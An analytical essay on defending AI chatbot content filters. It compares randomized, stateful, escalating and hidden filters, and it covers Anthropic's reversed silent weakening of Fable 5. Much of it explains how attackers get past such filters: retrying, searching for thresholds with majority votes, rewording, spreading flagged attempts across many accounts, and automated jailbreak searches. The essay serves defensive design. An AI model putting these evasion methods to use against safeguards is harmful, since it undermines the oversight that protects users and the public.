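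But if the penalty for detection is only 0.5, the risk of detection would have to rise by an impossible 200 percentage points, so the attacker goes for the biggest reward. The result therefore depends on how much the attacker loses by being detected. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret this loss as the future attacks that an exposed attacker can no longer carry out, which is realistic if the company suspends accounts or limits attempts, but not if a blocked user can just try again. Their attacker also keeps the reward after detection, like the seller of a malicious app who has made money before the app store removes it. With a filter that blocks an answer before anyone reads it, the attacker gets nothing from that attempt.

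In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) model a defender who picks a classifier at random from a range of similar ones, and an attacker who picks at random from a range of ways to alter the data. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know the exact classifier has to change each attack more to get the same share past it. That would matter for AI filters too, because Cunningham and colleagues found that heavy disguises can make a model's answers less useful.

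In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, the approach gave a better trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms than the leading secure classifiers of the time, even against attacks its designers hadn't planned for. This is probably the best experimental evidence for making a filter's answers random. But the method also trains the classifier against simulated attacks, so randomness may account for only part of the improvement.

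### What retries do to a random filter

In these games, the attacker gets one move, but a chatbot user can send the same message again. If a filter blocks each attempt independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.95 and 20 attempts, that chance is about 64%.

| Chance of blocking each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
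|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A fixed filter can do much better against repeated attempts than a random filter with the same average error rate. Suppose a random filter blocks each attempt at a harmful request 95% of the time. If a user tries 100 different harmful requests once each, about five get through. If the user tries each one 20 times, about 64 get through at least once. If the company instead draws one random verdict for each request, with the same odds, and keeps it permanently, about five still get through, but the other 95 stay blocked however often the user resends them.

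Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, they demonstrated it on a well-known defence for image classifiers, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise patterns every time. As the number of attempts rose, the random version's accuracy fell below that of the fixed one, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defence's inventors recommended.

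Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the protection came from randomness. They made fixed versions of three random defences and attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. For two of the defences, the fixed version resisted attacks about as well as the random one, as long as the voting defence used at least five noisy copies. The third defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with a second model. It classified 88% of the attacked images correctly when the noise was random, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Most of the protection came from the voting and the cleaning, which a company can use without randomness.

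These were image classifiers, and attackers with full access to a model face different problems from people who see only its decisions. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who search by sending queries, which is how people probe a chatbot's filter. Randomness makes each answer less informative, so the search takes longer, but this doesn't hinder users who resend the same request, because they don't need to search.

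Game theory can hide this problem because it often deals in averages. *MAGIC* (2026), which models the contest between an attacking and a defending language model, criticises an earlier safety guarantee for covering only the defender's average answer to a prompt. Some answers can then be harmful as long as others make up for them, and a user who retries is looking for the harmful ones.

Retrying is likely to work only if the user has many attempts. Someone who gets three tries at a filter that blocks 95% of the time has a 14% chance of success, so a limit on attempts per account would make randomness much less risky. The limit would also make a fixed filter harder to probe.

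### Averaging out the noise

Randomness is also meant to hide where the limit is, but repetition defeats this purpose too. A user who sends the toy filter the same request 100 times and counts the blocks gets a good estimate of how often the filter blocks it. For the request at 0.75, the count would typically be 75, give or take four. Sending four times as many messages halves the typical error in the estimate.

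The user can then run the halving search as before, taking the majority of 100 answers at each step. Ten steps take 1,000 messages instead of ten and locate the middle of the threshold's range to within about a hundredth. Sending that many messages by hand would be tedious, but a program can do it easily.

Making a search take more queries still has some value. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) restates a proof that adding randomness to a classifier can guarantee a minimum number of queries for an attack, while at most doubling the classifier's error rate. But the guaranteed number shrinks as the inputs gain dimensions, and the space of possible requests to a chatbot has a great many.

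Altering a filter's scores works better than altering its verdicts. People can copy an image classifier by training a new model on the probabilities it returns. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a defense that alters those probabilities as much as it can without ever changing the top answer. On one standard set of images, the defense lowered the copy's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points and left the original's unchanged. The alterations are calculated, not random, so repeating a query doesn't help remove them. But the defense doesn't affect a copier who uses only the top answers. It could suit a moderation service that returns scores, such as OpenAI's, but most chatbot users see only whether a request got through.

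### Fixing the random choice in advance

Supporters of randomness can answer both problems well by fixing the random choice for each request. A filter could derive its noise from the text of the request and a secret key. The threshold would then vary between requests in a way outsiders could not predict, but it would stay the same whenever a request was repeated, so resending it would achieve nothing.

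Database designers have tried making answers random. Diffix, a system that lets analysts ask statistical questions about personal data, adds noise to its answers to protect individuals. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Diffix Elm*, explain that if the noise were new each time, analysts could remove it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Diffix therefore uses "sticky noise", which stays the same whenever the question is the same. This lets it allow an unlimited number of questions.

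The same question can take many forms, which is a problem for sticky noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the system, shows that an analyst could still have averaged away noise that depended only on the question as a whole. The designers therefore added separate noise for each condition in a question, so that an unchanged condition would keep its noise even when others changed. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), by outside researchers, reports that logically equivalent questions could still receive independent noise. The 2022 version allows only a handful of database commands, which leaves far fewer ways to ask the same question.

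A chatbot can't restrict its users to a handful of commands, so they can reword their requests. If a filter's noise depends on the wording, every rewording draws a new random number, and 20 rewordings give a user roughly the same chance as 20 retries of a fully random filter. Tying the noise to the meaning would solve this, but the filter would then have to recognise when two requests mean the same thing, and a filter that could do so reliably would need noise much less.

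The company could instead fix the choice for each user, for example by permanently assigning every account to one of two classifiers. Users then couldn't reach the other classifier by resending or rewording a request. This would also improve on a single fixed filter, because a jailbreak that beats only one of the classifiers would work for only half of the accounts, and a user who published it couldn't promise that it would work for everyone else.

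However, attackers can open more accounts. Someone with five has a 97% chance that at least one faces the weaker classifier, and Ullah and Khojasteh mention a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Honest users would also get unequal treatment for as long as they kept their accounts, without knowing why.

### Refusals that vary by accident

Many AI services already give users some of the extra chances that a random filter would, because resending a request can produce a different answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often language models respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. It tested four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails collection, with each prompt repeated 20 times.

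The 20 runs combined four temperatures with five random seeds. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The seed is the starting point for the random numbers. Another language model then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got at least two different labels. Labels varied more by chance at higher temperatures. When only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest temperature.

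Not all of these flips are dangerous. Many were between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 25% to 11%. Some flips probably came from the labelling model. For the two tested models where he could compare labels from two labelling models, the rate fell from 27% to 18% when he used only answers on which the labels agreed. Instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. In the more detailed results for Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were highly unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

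Someone who retries needs the model to comply only once. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13%. Among those, the typical request needed about two attempts, and 69% needed no more than five. In the other 87%, none of the 20 attempts produced full compliance. Retrying therefore works quickly on some requests and perhaps not at all on others, a difference the formula can't capture with a single *q* for all requests.

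Larsen tested the models' own refusals, without a separate filter, and warns that larger models may behave differently. A classifier that compares a score with a threshold should also vary much less than a model that writes an answer, because tiny changes in the score matter only very near the threshold.

He recommends low temperatures for uses where safety is critical, and voting among several answers where the stakes are high. Voting reduces randomness by making the more common verdict even more common. If a filter blocks a request 95% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts blocks it 99.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through falls from 64% to about 14%. But voting also makes a filter more consistent in its mistakes. If it blocks a request only 40% of the time when it should block it, voting lowers the rate to 35%.

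### A defence of variability

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making language models fully deterministic. They distinguish the randomness that developers build in, through settings such as temperature, from the variation that remains when those settings are at zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on which other users' requests the machine is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference in rounding can change the model's choice, and everything it writes afterwards. Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then usually runs more slowly.

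The paper's main argument is that a language model represents a range of possible answers, so looking at only one is misleading. One experiment tested 17 models on four standard language tests and on reworded versions of the questions. It compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote among ten varied answers. On the reworded questions, Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with the vote and 79% to 82% with the single answer. Most blocked users try rewording their requests, so a filter with the same advantage would be valuable. The variation helps by producing different answers to count, but the vote removes most of it before anyone sees the result.

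They also argue that testing a model's safety with one fixed answer per prompt makes the model look more robust than it is, because rare harmful answers never appear. Under their version of the retry formula, if 1% of a model's possible answers to a prompt are harmful, 16 random answers have about a 15% chance of including one. In what they call simulations, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6% of the time with one fixed answer and 32% of the time when the attacker could choose among eight random ones.

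This is a strong argument for testing models many times, but it is also an argument against letting attackers retry prompts on a random filter. If the service always gave the same fixed answer to a prompt, resending it would leave the attacker's success rate at 6%. That low figure is misleading only when the model gives fixed answers in testing but random ones to users.

Joshi and colleagues make one point that directly favours random filters, which is that an exploit found in a deterministic filter can be reproduced reliably. An attack that works one time in 20 is a nuisance to anyone who needs it to work at each of 30 successive steps. If they can retry freely, though, each step takes 20 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 600 messages instead of 30. Whether that stops anyone depends on what the messages cost and whether the company notices them.

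Consistent answers still help engineers fix a filter. Joshi and colleagues themselves want exact replay for reconstructing past incidents and for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A company that randomizes its filter would need to record the random choice behind every verdict, or its engineers may be unable to reproduce a jailbreak that a user reports.

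## The case for growing stricter as attempts accumulate

A limit on attempts makes any filter harder to probe, whether its answers are fixed or random. Supporters of escalation also treat the attempts themselves as evidence. One borderline request provides little information about its sender, but someone who sends a tenth close variation after nine refusals wants the answer badly. A stateless filter cannot detect this because it judges every message as if it were the first.

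Repeated attempts are stronger evidence of bad intent when honest people give up sooner. Suppose one in 100 people whose requests get blocked means harm, and that after each refusal 95% of the malicious ones send another variation but only half of the honest ones do. Each new variation then multiplies the odds of bad intent by 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5). The chance that the sender means harm rises from 1% to 20% after five variations and to 86% after ten.

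With one malicious sender in 1,000, refusing is better only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. Among people who have each sent five variations, about 200 in 1,000 mean harm, so refusing is better once the harm is more than four times the benefit. The filter can apply one rule to everyone and still treat newcomers and persistent users differently, because the rule takes their history into account.

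The numbers are invented, though, and the result depends heavily on them. A virologist whose work depends on an answer will give up after fewer than half of refusals. If honest people send another variation after 80% of refusals, ten variations raise the chance of bad intent only to about 5%.

### From closer scrutiny to suspension

Even when the chance of bad intent is 20%, four out of five people under suspicion are honest. The early steps should therefore cause them little inconvenience and be easy to undo.

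| Step | Effect on someone who is probing | How the service could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater caution for the rest of the conversation | Ambiguous follow-up questions get general answers, not details | After several clearly harmless messages |
| A question about purpose | The user has to give a reason that later messages may contradict | As soon as a plausible answer fits the conversation |
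| A lower threshold for the account | More borderline requests fail | After a set period with few or no flags |
| Slower service | An automated search takes much longer | Automatically, after a pause |
| A warning | The user knows that the account is at risk | After some months of good conduct |
| Human review | A person reads the whole run of attempts | When the reviewer clears the flags |
| Suspension | The user needs another account | After a fixed term or a successful appeal |
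| Links between accounts | A new account inherits the old one's record | When a reviewer finds that the accounts only share a home, office or device |

Filters often block honest people whose messages lack context. Asking about their purpose lets them supply it, although anyone can lie. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses can say that she is checking a prescription, and her next questions will probably fit that explanation. For the most dangerous subjects, an explanation that nobody can check shouldn't be enough to get an answer, and verified access is safer.

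Lowering the threshold for one account provides some of the protection of a wide safety margin while blocking far fewer harmless requests, because the stricter threshold applies only to people with a run of flagged attempts.

Delays mainly hinder automated attempts to get past a filter. A one-minute wait after each message lengthens a 1,000-message search from perhaps 17 minutes to 17 hours, but adds only three minutes for someone who types three questions.

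Each increase in strictness needs to be reversible, because the filter's ordinary mistakes add up. If someone sends 200 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, they collect ten flags in about five months. If the service closes accounts at ten flags and flags never expire, this person will lose their account without having done anything wrong. If it counts only the past month's flags, the chance of reaching ten in any given month is about one in 25,000.

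That calculation assumes that false positives occur at random, but the fallbacks on Fable 5 showed that they don't. A biologist whose work triggers the filter in a fifth of those 200 messages would reach ten flags in about a week. A company with a wide safety margin therefore has to give little or no weight to blocked requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless, instead of simply counting blocks.

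### Recognising a run of attempts

To count variations, a filter has to detect when a new message is a variation of an old one. Storing and comparing whole messages takes a lot of storage and computation and creates privacy risks, so stateful systems usually store a compact representation of each message, such as a list of numbers or a short code. They compare each new representation with earlier ones and flag any cluster of similar messages that ordinary use would be unlikely to produce.

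The method comes from research on image classifiers, which people can fool by changing a picture very slightly. Finding the right change usually takes thousands of attempts with slightly different versions of the picture. Recognising each altered picture had proved very difficult, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that defenders should look for this search instead.

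They trained a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to a picture and a rotated or brightened copy of it. For every new image, their system calculated the average distance between its numbers and those of the 50 most similar images the same account had sent before, and flagged the image if this average was too small. They set the limit so that the system would flag only 0.1% of a standard collection of small photographs sent in random order.

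Two well-known attacks always succeeded, but one set off an average of 288 flags along the way and the other 6,377. Chen and colleagues assumed that the service would close an account at each flag, so an attacker would need that many accounts. The best attack they designed to avoid the detector succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts. Against a simpler detector that compared images pixel by pixel, the same attack needed only 12, so most of the protection came from recognising similar images even when their pixels had changed.

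A false positive rate of 0.1% is high if a single flag closes an account. A customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of losing the account if each image had a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares images across all accounts, so attackers gain nothing by switching accounts. It turns samples of each image into short codes that can't be turned back into the picture, and checks them against the codes of other recent images. It detected most of the attacks tested within two to six images. Because it rejected each flagged image and kept checking new ones, even persistent attackers never succeeded. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' system cleared its records after each flag, and 78% to 100% of persistent attackers got past it.

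Comparing queries across accounts would be riskier for a chatbot, because thousands of students may ask the same homework question on the same evening, while two strangers rarely send nearly identical photographs. Li and colleagues designed their system for images and left language to later work.

A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more innocent queries that happen to look alike. Designers chose the balance by trial and error until Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rates that a general class of stateful defenses can achieve. Better engineering can improve the trade-off, but designers still have to choose a balance.

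### Similar messages and deliberate searches

Using evidence beyond similarity can improve the balance. Frames from a fixed security camera look almost the same, so a detector that relies on similarity alone will mistake them for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds a test of the scores that the classifier gives to a run of similar images. Scores for camera frames vary without a trend, but scores during an attack tend to drift because the attacker chooses each image in response to earlier results. The system collects at least 15 similar images, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether their scores depend on earlier ones.

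For each of five attacks, Lee and colleagues took 20 attack sequences and hid the first 50 images of each among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. They ran the experiment on two collections of pictures, one small and one larger in size, with these average results:

| System | Attack images detected (small / larger pictures) | False positive rate (small / larger pictures) |
|---|---|---|
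| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted to improve accuracy | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Similarity plus scores | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

The paper defines its false positive rate inconsistently, so the differences between the systems are more trustworthy than the rates. The new system typically needed 20 images to identify an attack on the small pictures and 45 on the larger ones. Lee and colleagues also got past Blacklight with little probing, so a company has to protect its similarity measure as well as its filter.

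A content filter could use the same idea, since it can score every message even if the user never sees the score. A run of variations whose scores sink steadily towards the threshold would look like a search. But an honest person who rewords a blocked question is also responding to the last verdict and hoping for a lower score. Camera frames are an easy case because no verdict affects what the camera records next. The experiment therefore shows that scores can distinguish a search from a coincidence, but not a malicious search from an honest one.

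### Stateful detection in conversations

The closest equivalent for text is AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues presented in October 2026 in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It looks for people trying to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model.

AdvGuard turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning, and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session if the two are similar enough. Repeated reformulations grow into a cluster, while unrelated questions mostly stay separate. The system adds up the similarities within each cluster and uses a statistical test to find totals that are improbably large. A small neural network then examines the pattern of links, because someone editing an essay also sends many similar messages. This analysis requires a cluster of at least 30 messages, so until then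 AdvGuard relies on a detector that judges each message alone.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four automated attacks with five collections of ordinary prompts, with nine harmless messages for every attack message. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the harmless messages came from ordinary multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack message and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones.

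Memory made a large difference. On those conversations, the detector that judged messages one at a time caught 69% of the attack messages, and adding the cluster test raised this to 100%. But on one set of conversations, the cluster test wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless messages. The neural network cut this to 3.2%, which suggests that the pattern of links helps to tell an attack from an honest conversation that stays on one subject.

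AdvGuard wasn't designed to detect people looking for a jailbreak, and it may work less well against them. The attacks in the test came from programs that produce many similar messages, but someone who rewrites a question a dozen times by hand never reaches the 30 messages the cluster test needs. The system also doesn't look for attacks spread over several accounts, and it clears its memory regularly, for example every 24 hours.

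Counting similar messages can also miss a conversation that gradually moves from a harmless subject to a harmful one. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that summarizes the conversation as a list of 2,048 numbers, which it updates after each message. A classifier uses the list and the latest message to estimate whether the user is attempting an attack. The list stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so the system takes only about 19 milliseconds per message.

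The team, who work for the security company Highflame, tested the system on 210 attack conversations and 800 harmless ones. It caught 83% of the attacks, after an average of 4.2 turns, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. Those rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta that tied for second place overall, caught 60% of the attacks. The attack conversations had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the harmless ones, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

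Giving a filter more history doesn't always help. Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four general language models and safety models on whole conversations and on just the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse. The researchers suspect that the harmless early messages dilute the signs of an attack.

About one in five conversations in the test was an attack, far more than a real service would see. If one in 1,000 were, the same error rates would produce more than 40 false alarms for every attack caught. A flag this unreliable might justify lowering the threshold for the rest of the conversation, or asking the user about their purpose, but it is far too weak to justify closing an account.

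### The price of a flagged attempt

Escalation makes probing more expensive, so it is useful even if it doesn't identify every attacker. If a search needs 1,000 flagged attempts and the service closes an account after ten, the attacker needs 100 accounts. At $20 per account, the search would cost $2,000. In general, a search with *N* flagged attempts costs *N* × *c* / *k*, where *c* is the price of an account and *k* is the number of flagged attempts the service allows per account. Lowering the limit from ten to five would double the cost but would also catch more honest people. Raising the price of an account would increase the cost without changing the limit.

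Chen and colleagues estimated what their defence would cost an attacker who kept to a single account and avoided every flag. At Google's image-recognition prices at the time, fooling the classifier once would cost about $1,500 if the service kept records of each account's last 10,000 images, compared with about $20 without the defence. If the service instead kept records of every image for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. Storing those records would cost the company at most 14 cents a month per user. The estimate of the attacker's costs even assumes that the attacker knows in advance which images would trigger a flag.

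Accounts can be very cheap, however. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, Hearn (2014), who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's anti-abuse team, reports that spammers could buy Gmail accounts for about $25 per thousand when Google began to filter sign-ups. The team quadrupled the price to about $100 per thousand, but at that rate the 100 accounts in the example would still cost only $10. Pushing the price higher was hard because Google let people with suspicious sign-ups verify themselves by phone, and at that price spammers found it worthwhile to buy SIM cards in bulk.

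From about 2010, pressure on one source of accounts also drove some spammers to break into existing accounts with stolen passwords. Google took about two and a half years to bring this under control. A stolen account is especially useful to someone probing a filter that considers past behaviour, because it comes with an honest person's record. If the service suspends the account, it punishes the owner for the thief's attempts.

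Attackers with many accounts can make many attempts while keeping each account under the limit. If a service closes an account at ten flags in a month, an attacker who stops at nine each month keeps the account. Making 1,000 flagged attempts this way would take more than nine years with one account but about five weeks with 100. The campaign to copy Claude's abilities used 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so under this rule it could have made more than 200,000 flagged attempts in a month without losing any of them. That is roughly as many attempts as Anthropic's testers needed to find one high-risk weakness in its newest filter system.

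### What Gmail's sender reputations add

The main answer to users who can easily open new accounts is to link their accounts to each other, and Gmail used a version of this. It gave each sender a reputation from 0 to 100, where 70 meant that about 30% of the sender's mail seemed to be spam. It also gave reputations to other features of a message, such as the websites it linked to, and these reputations affected each other. If a message from an unknown address contained a link with a bad reputation, the address got a bad reputation too. According to Hearn, a spammer who forgot to change even one detail could lose every address and link at once. An AI company could link accounts by payment card, phone number and device, although people in one family or office may share some of these.

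Gmail calculated each sender's reputation as a moving average, so old behaviour gradually stopped counting and a sender who improved would recover. Gmail had to let mail from unknown senders through to learn about them, and spammers tried to send as much as possible before their reputations fell. Google's first system took hours to update, so Google built one that recalculated scores continuously. A program can probe a chatbot as fast as a spammer can send mail, so a count of flagged attempts that the service updates overnight would be of little use.

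But Gmail could correct its filter's mistakes using evidence that an AI service lacks. Its users could report spam or rescue a message from the spam folder, and the system gave their reports much more weight than the filter's own verdicts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a harmful answer and gets it is unlikely to report it. If the count of suspicious attempts comes only from the filter, then a filter that misjudges a biologist's questions will keep raising her count. Human reviewers can correct these errors, but they can't match the volume of reports that Gmail received.

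### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

Both companies already use many of these steps. Under Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for one account. It may remove the stricter filters after a period with few or no violations, but the document doesn't specify how long that period is.

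Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn people it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. The policy forbids jailbreaking without permission, using several accounts to avoid detection, and returning on another account after a ban. It also states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which fits the company's wide safety margin.

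Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. The first figure covers every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country, so it doesn't show how many accounts Anthropic banned for testing the filters.

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the reasons for a warning. A warning doesn't suspend the account, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent closure. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company considers both the severity of a violation and any earlier ones when deciding how to respond.

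The companies also respond to suspicion within a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that classifiers can change how the model interprets and answers certain messages mid-conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to set limits when a conversation starts moving towards threats of violence. When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, the company may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

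Shared accounts are a particular problem when a business builds a product on a company's model, since thousands of strangers may send messages through one account. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* states that warnings to these customers depend on the level of violations across the whole account. OpenAI asks such businesses to attach a separate identifier to each person's requests. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set level, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only the person responsible, but without identifiers it may cut off the entire organisation.

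Identifiers protect everyone else from one person's behaviour, but they leave that person little recourse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company completely blocks an identifier after detecting a violation with high confidence, and can't currently unblock it. It also asks developers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts. A mistaken block could therefore shut someone out of a product permanently, even if the developer agrees it was a mistake.

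OpenAI's milder measures are easier for users to tolerate. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check may delay an answer, and a notice of one doesn't mean that the company has found a violation. Some checks apply to the whole account, and OpenAI notes that reporting a mistaken block doesn't immediately remove them. This rule is sensible because an attacker could report a mistake as easily as a biologist could, but honest users may have to wait for the checks to end.

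## The case for hiding from users that they were filtered

Slowing, warning or suspending people who probe a filter makes it harder for them to learn which requests it blocks, but they still see the result of each request they send. Supporters of concealment would hide that result. A user running the halving search on the toy filter could then send a thousand requests and still not know which half of the range to try next.

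People looking for ways past a filter need feedback, as the programmer John Graham-Cumming found when he tested a spam filter. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute built an automated search that found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers. The search relied on knowing whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The post criticizes hidden filters but accepts that such a search becomes much harder when failure looks like a slightly worse answer.

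### Four things a service can hide

Suppose a filter wrongly flags a chemist's question about storing a solvent. The company could hide several different things from her.

| What the company hides | What the chemist sees | What she can do about the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | A notice that a filter blocked the request, without an explanation | Reword the question, appeal or ask elsewhere |
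| The verdict | No answer, or a vague error message | Ask elsewhere, though she may blame a technical fault and never report the mistake |
| The loss of quality | An answer that looks like the model's best but is weaker | Nothing, unless she notices |
| The truth | An answer that the company has deliberately made false | Nothing, and she may act on it |

Hiding the reason is compatible with honesty, because the chemist still knows she was refused. A vague error message is less honest, and one that blames busy servers is a lie. A weakened answer may contain no false sentences, but the company is passing it off as the product she chose. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction for Claude's own refusals. Claude doesn't have to explain why it declines, but it shouldn't present a watered-down answer as its best work.

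The least honest option isn't always the most harmful. Giving someone a slightly weaker poem without telling them does almost no harm, but an unexplained failure could delay a pharmacist whose patient needs urgent treatment.

### Spam folders and shadowbans

Email providers have hidden spam verdicts from senders for decades. A mail server can reject a suspicious message and return an error to the sender, or accept it and quietly move it to the recipient's spam folder. A spammer learns nothing from the second option, but an honest sender whose invoice lands there may wait weeks for a reply.

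Social platforms do something similar when they reduce the visibility of a user's posts without saying so, which users call shadowbanning. The posts look normal to their author, but few other people see them. This addresses a weakness of escalation, because suspended users know they need a new account, while shadowbanned users may keep posting from the old one.

With spam filters and hidden posts, someone other than the target can still see the original. The recipient can retrieve an invoice from the spam folder, and someone whose post is hidden can ask a friend whether it shows up. A chatbot user is both the sender and the recipient. If the company weakens an answer, the full version never exists, so the user can't retrieve it or ask someone else who has seen it.

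### The invisible restriction in Fable 5

Anthropic tried silent weakening for about two days in June 2026. Its launch post for Fable 5, on 9 June, listed three subjects on which filters would pass requests to a weaker model and tell the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic disclosed a fourth subject, frontier language model development, only in the 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with this, such as designing training systems or specialised chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the user.

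Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage and believes Anthropic had never before announced a silent restriction of this kind. Anthropic planned to weaken the model by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

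That is only three requests in 10,000, but they would have come from very few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower that share.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms. These reasons explained why the company wanted to withhold help, but not why it wanted to hide that it was doing so.

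Critics objected to both. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to run the visible filters, even if they were frustrating. He thought the hidden one misled users, and asked why the company hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research as well. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

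Some of these objections would also apply to an open refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from using the model to build frontier systems, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy by 11 June. In the revised *System Card* (2026), requests about frontier model development trigger the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. The company kept its argument for the restriction but removed the passage about invisibility and the 0.03% estimate.

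The revised document also shows that it is difficult to weaken a model selectively. Early prototypes of the hidden restriction caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs of distress.

### Fewer mistakes or visible ones

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards only when it stopped hiding them, in a post on X from its ClaudeDevs account on 11 June. The revised system card links to that post, and frb1 reproduces it in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. "Making the safeguards visible makes them easier to work around," the company wrote, and keeping them robust would mean more false positives until it improved the classifiers. It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner,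 but it now called that "the wrong tradeoff".

The best argument for concealment is that it could benefit honest users as a group. If people can't find a filter's boundary, the company can use a much narrower safety margin, so the filter affects fewer honest users.

The total harm from a filter's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose a visible filter wrongly stops ten requests in 10,000 and a hidden one wrongly weakens its answer to one. The hidden filter is better for honest users only if its mistake does less than ten times as much harm as each of the visible filter's mistakes. A programmer might lose five minutes to a visible fallback but a week to a subtly worse design for a training run. After that week, the programmer might also blame the idea instead of the answer.

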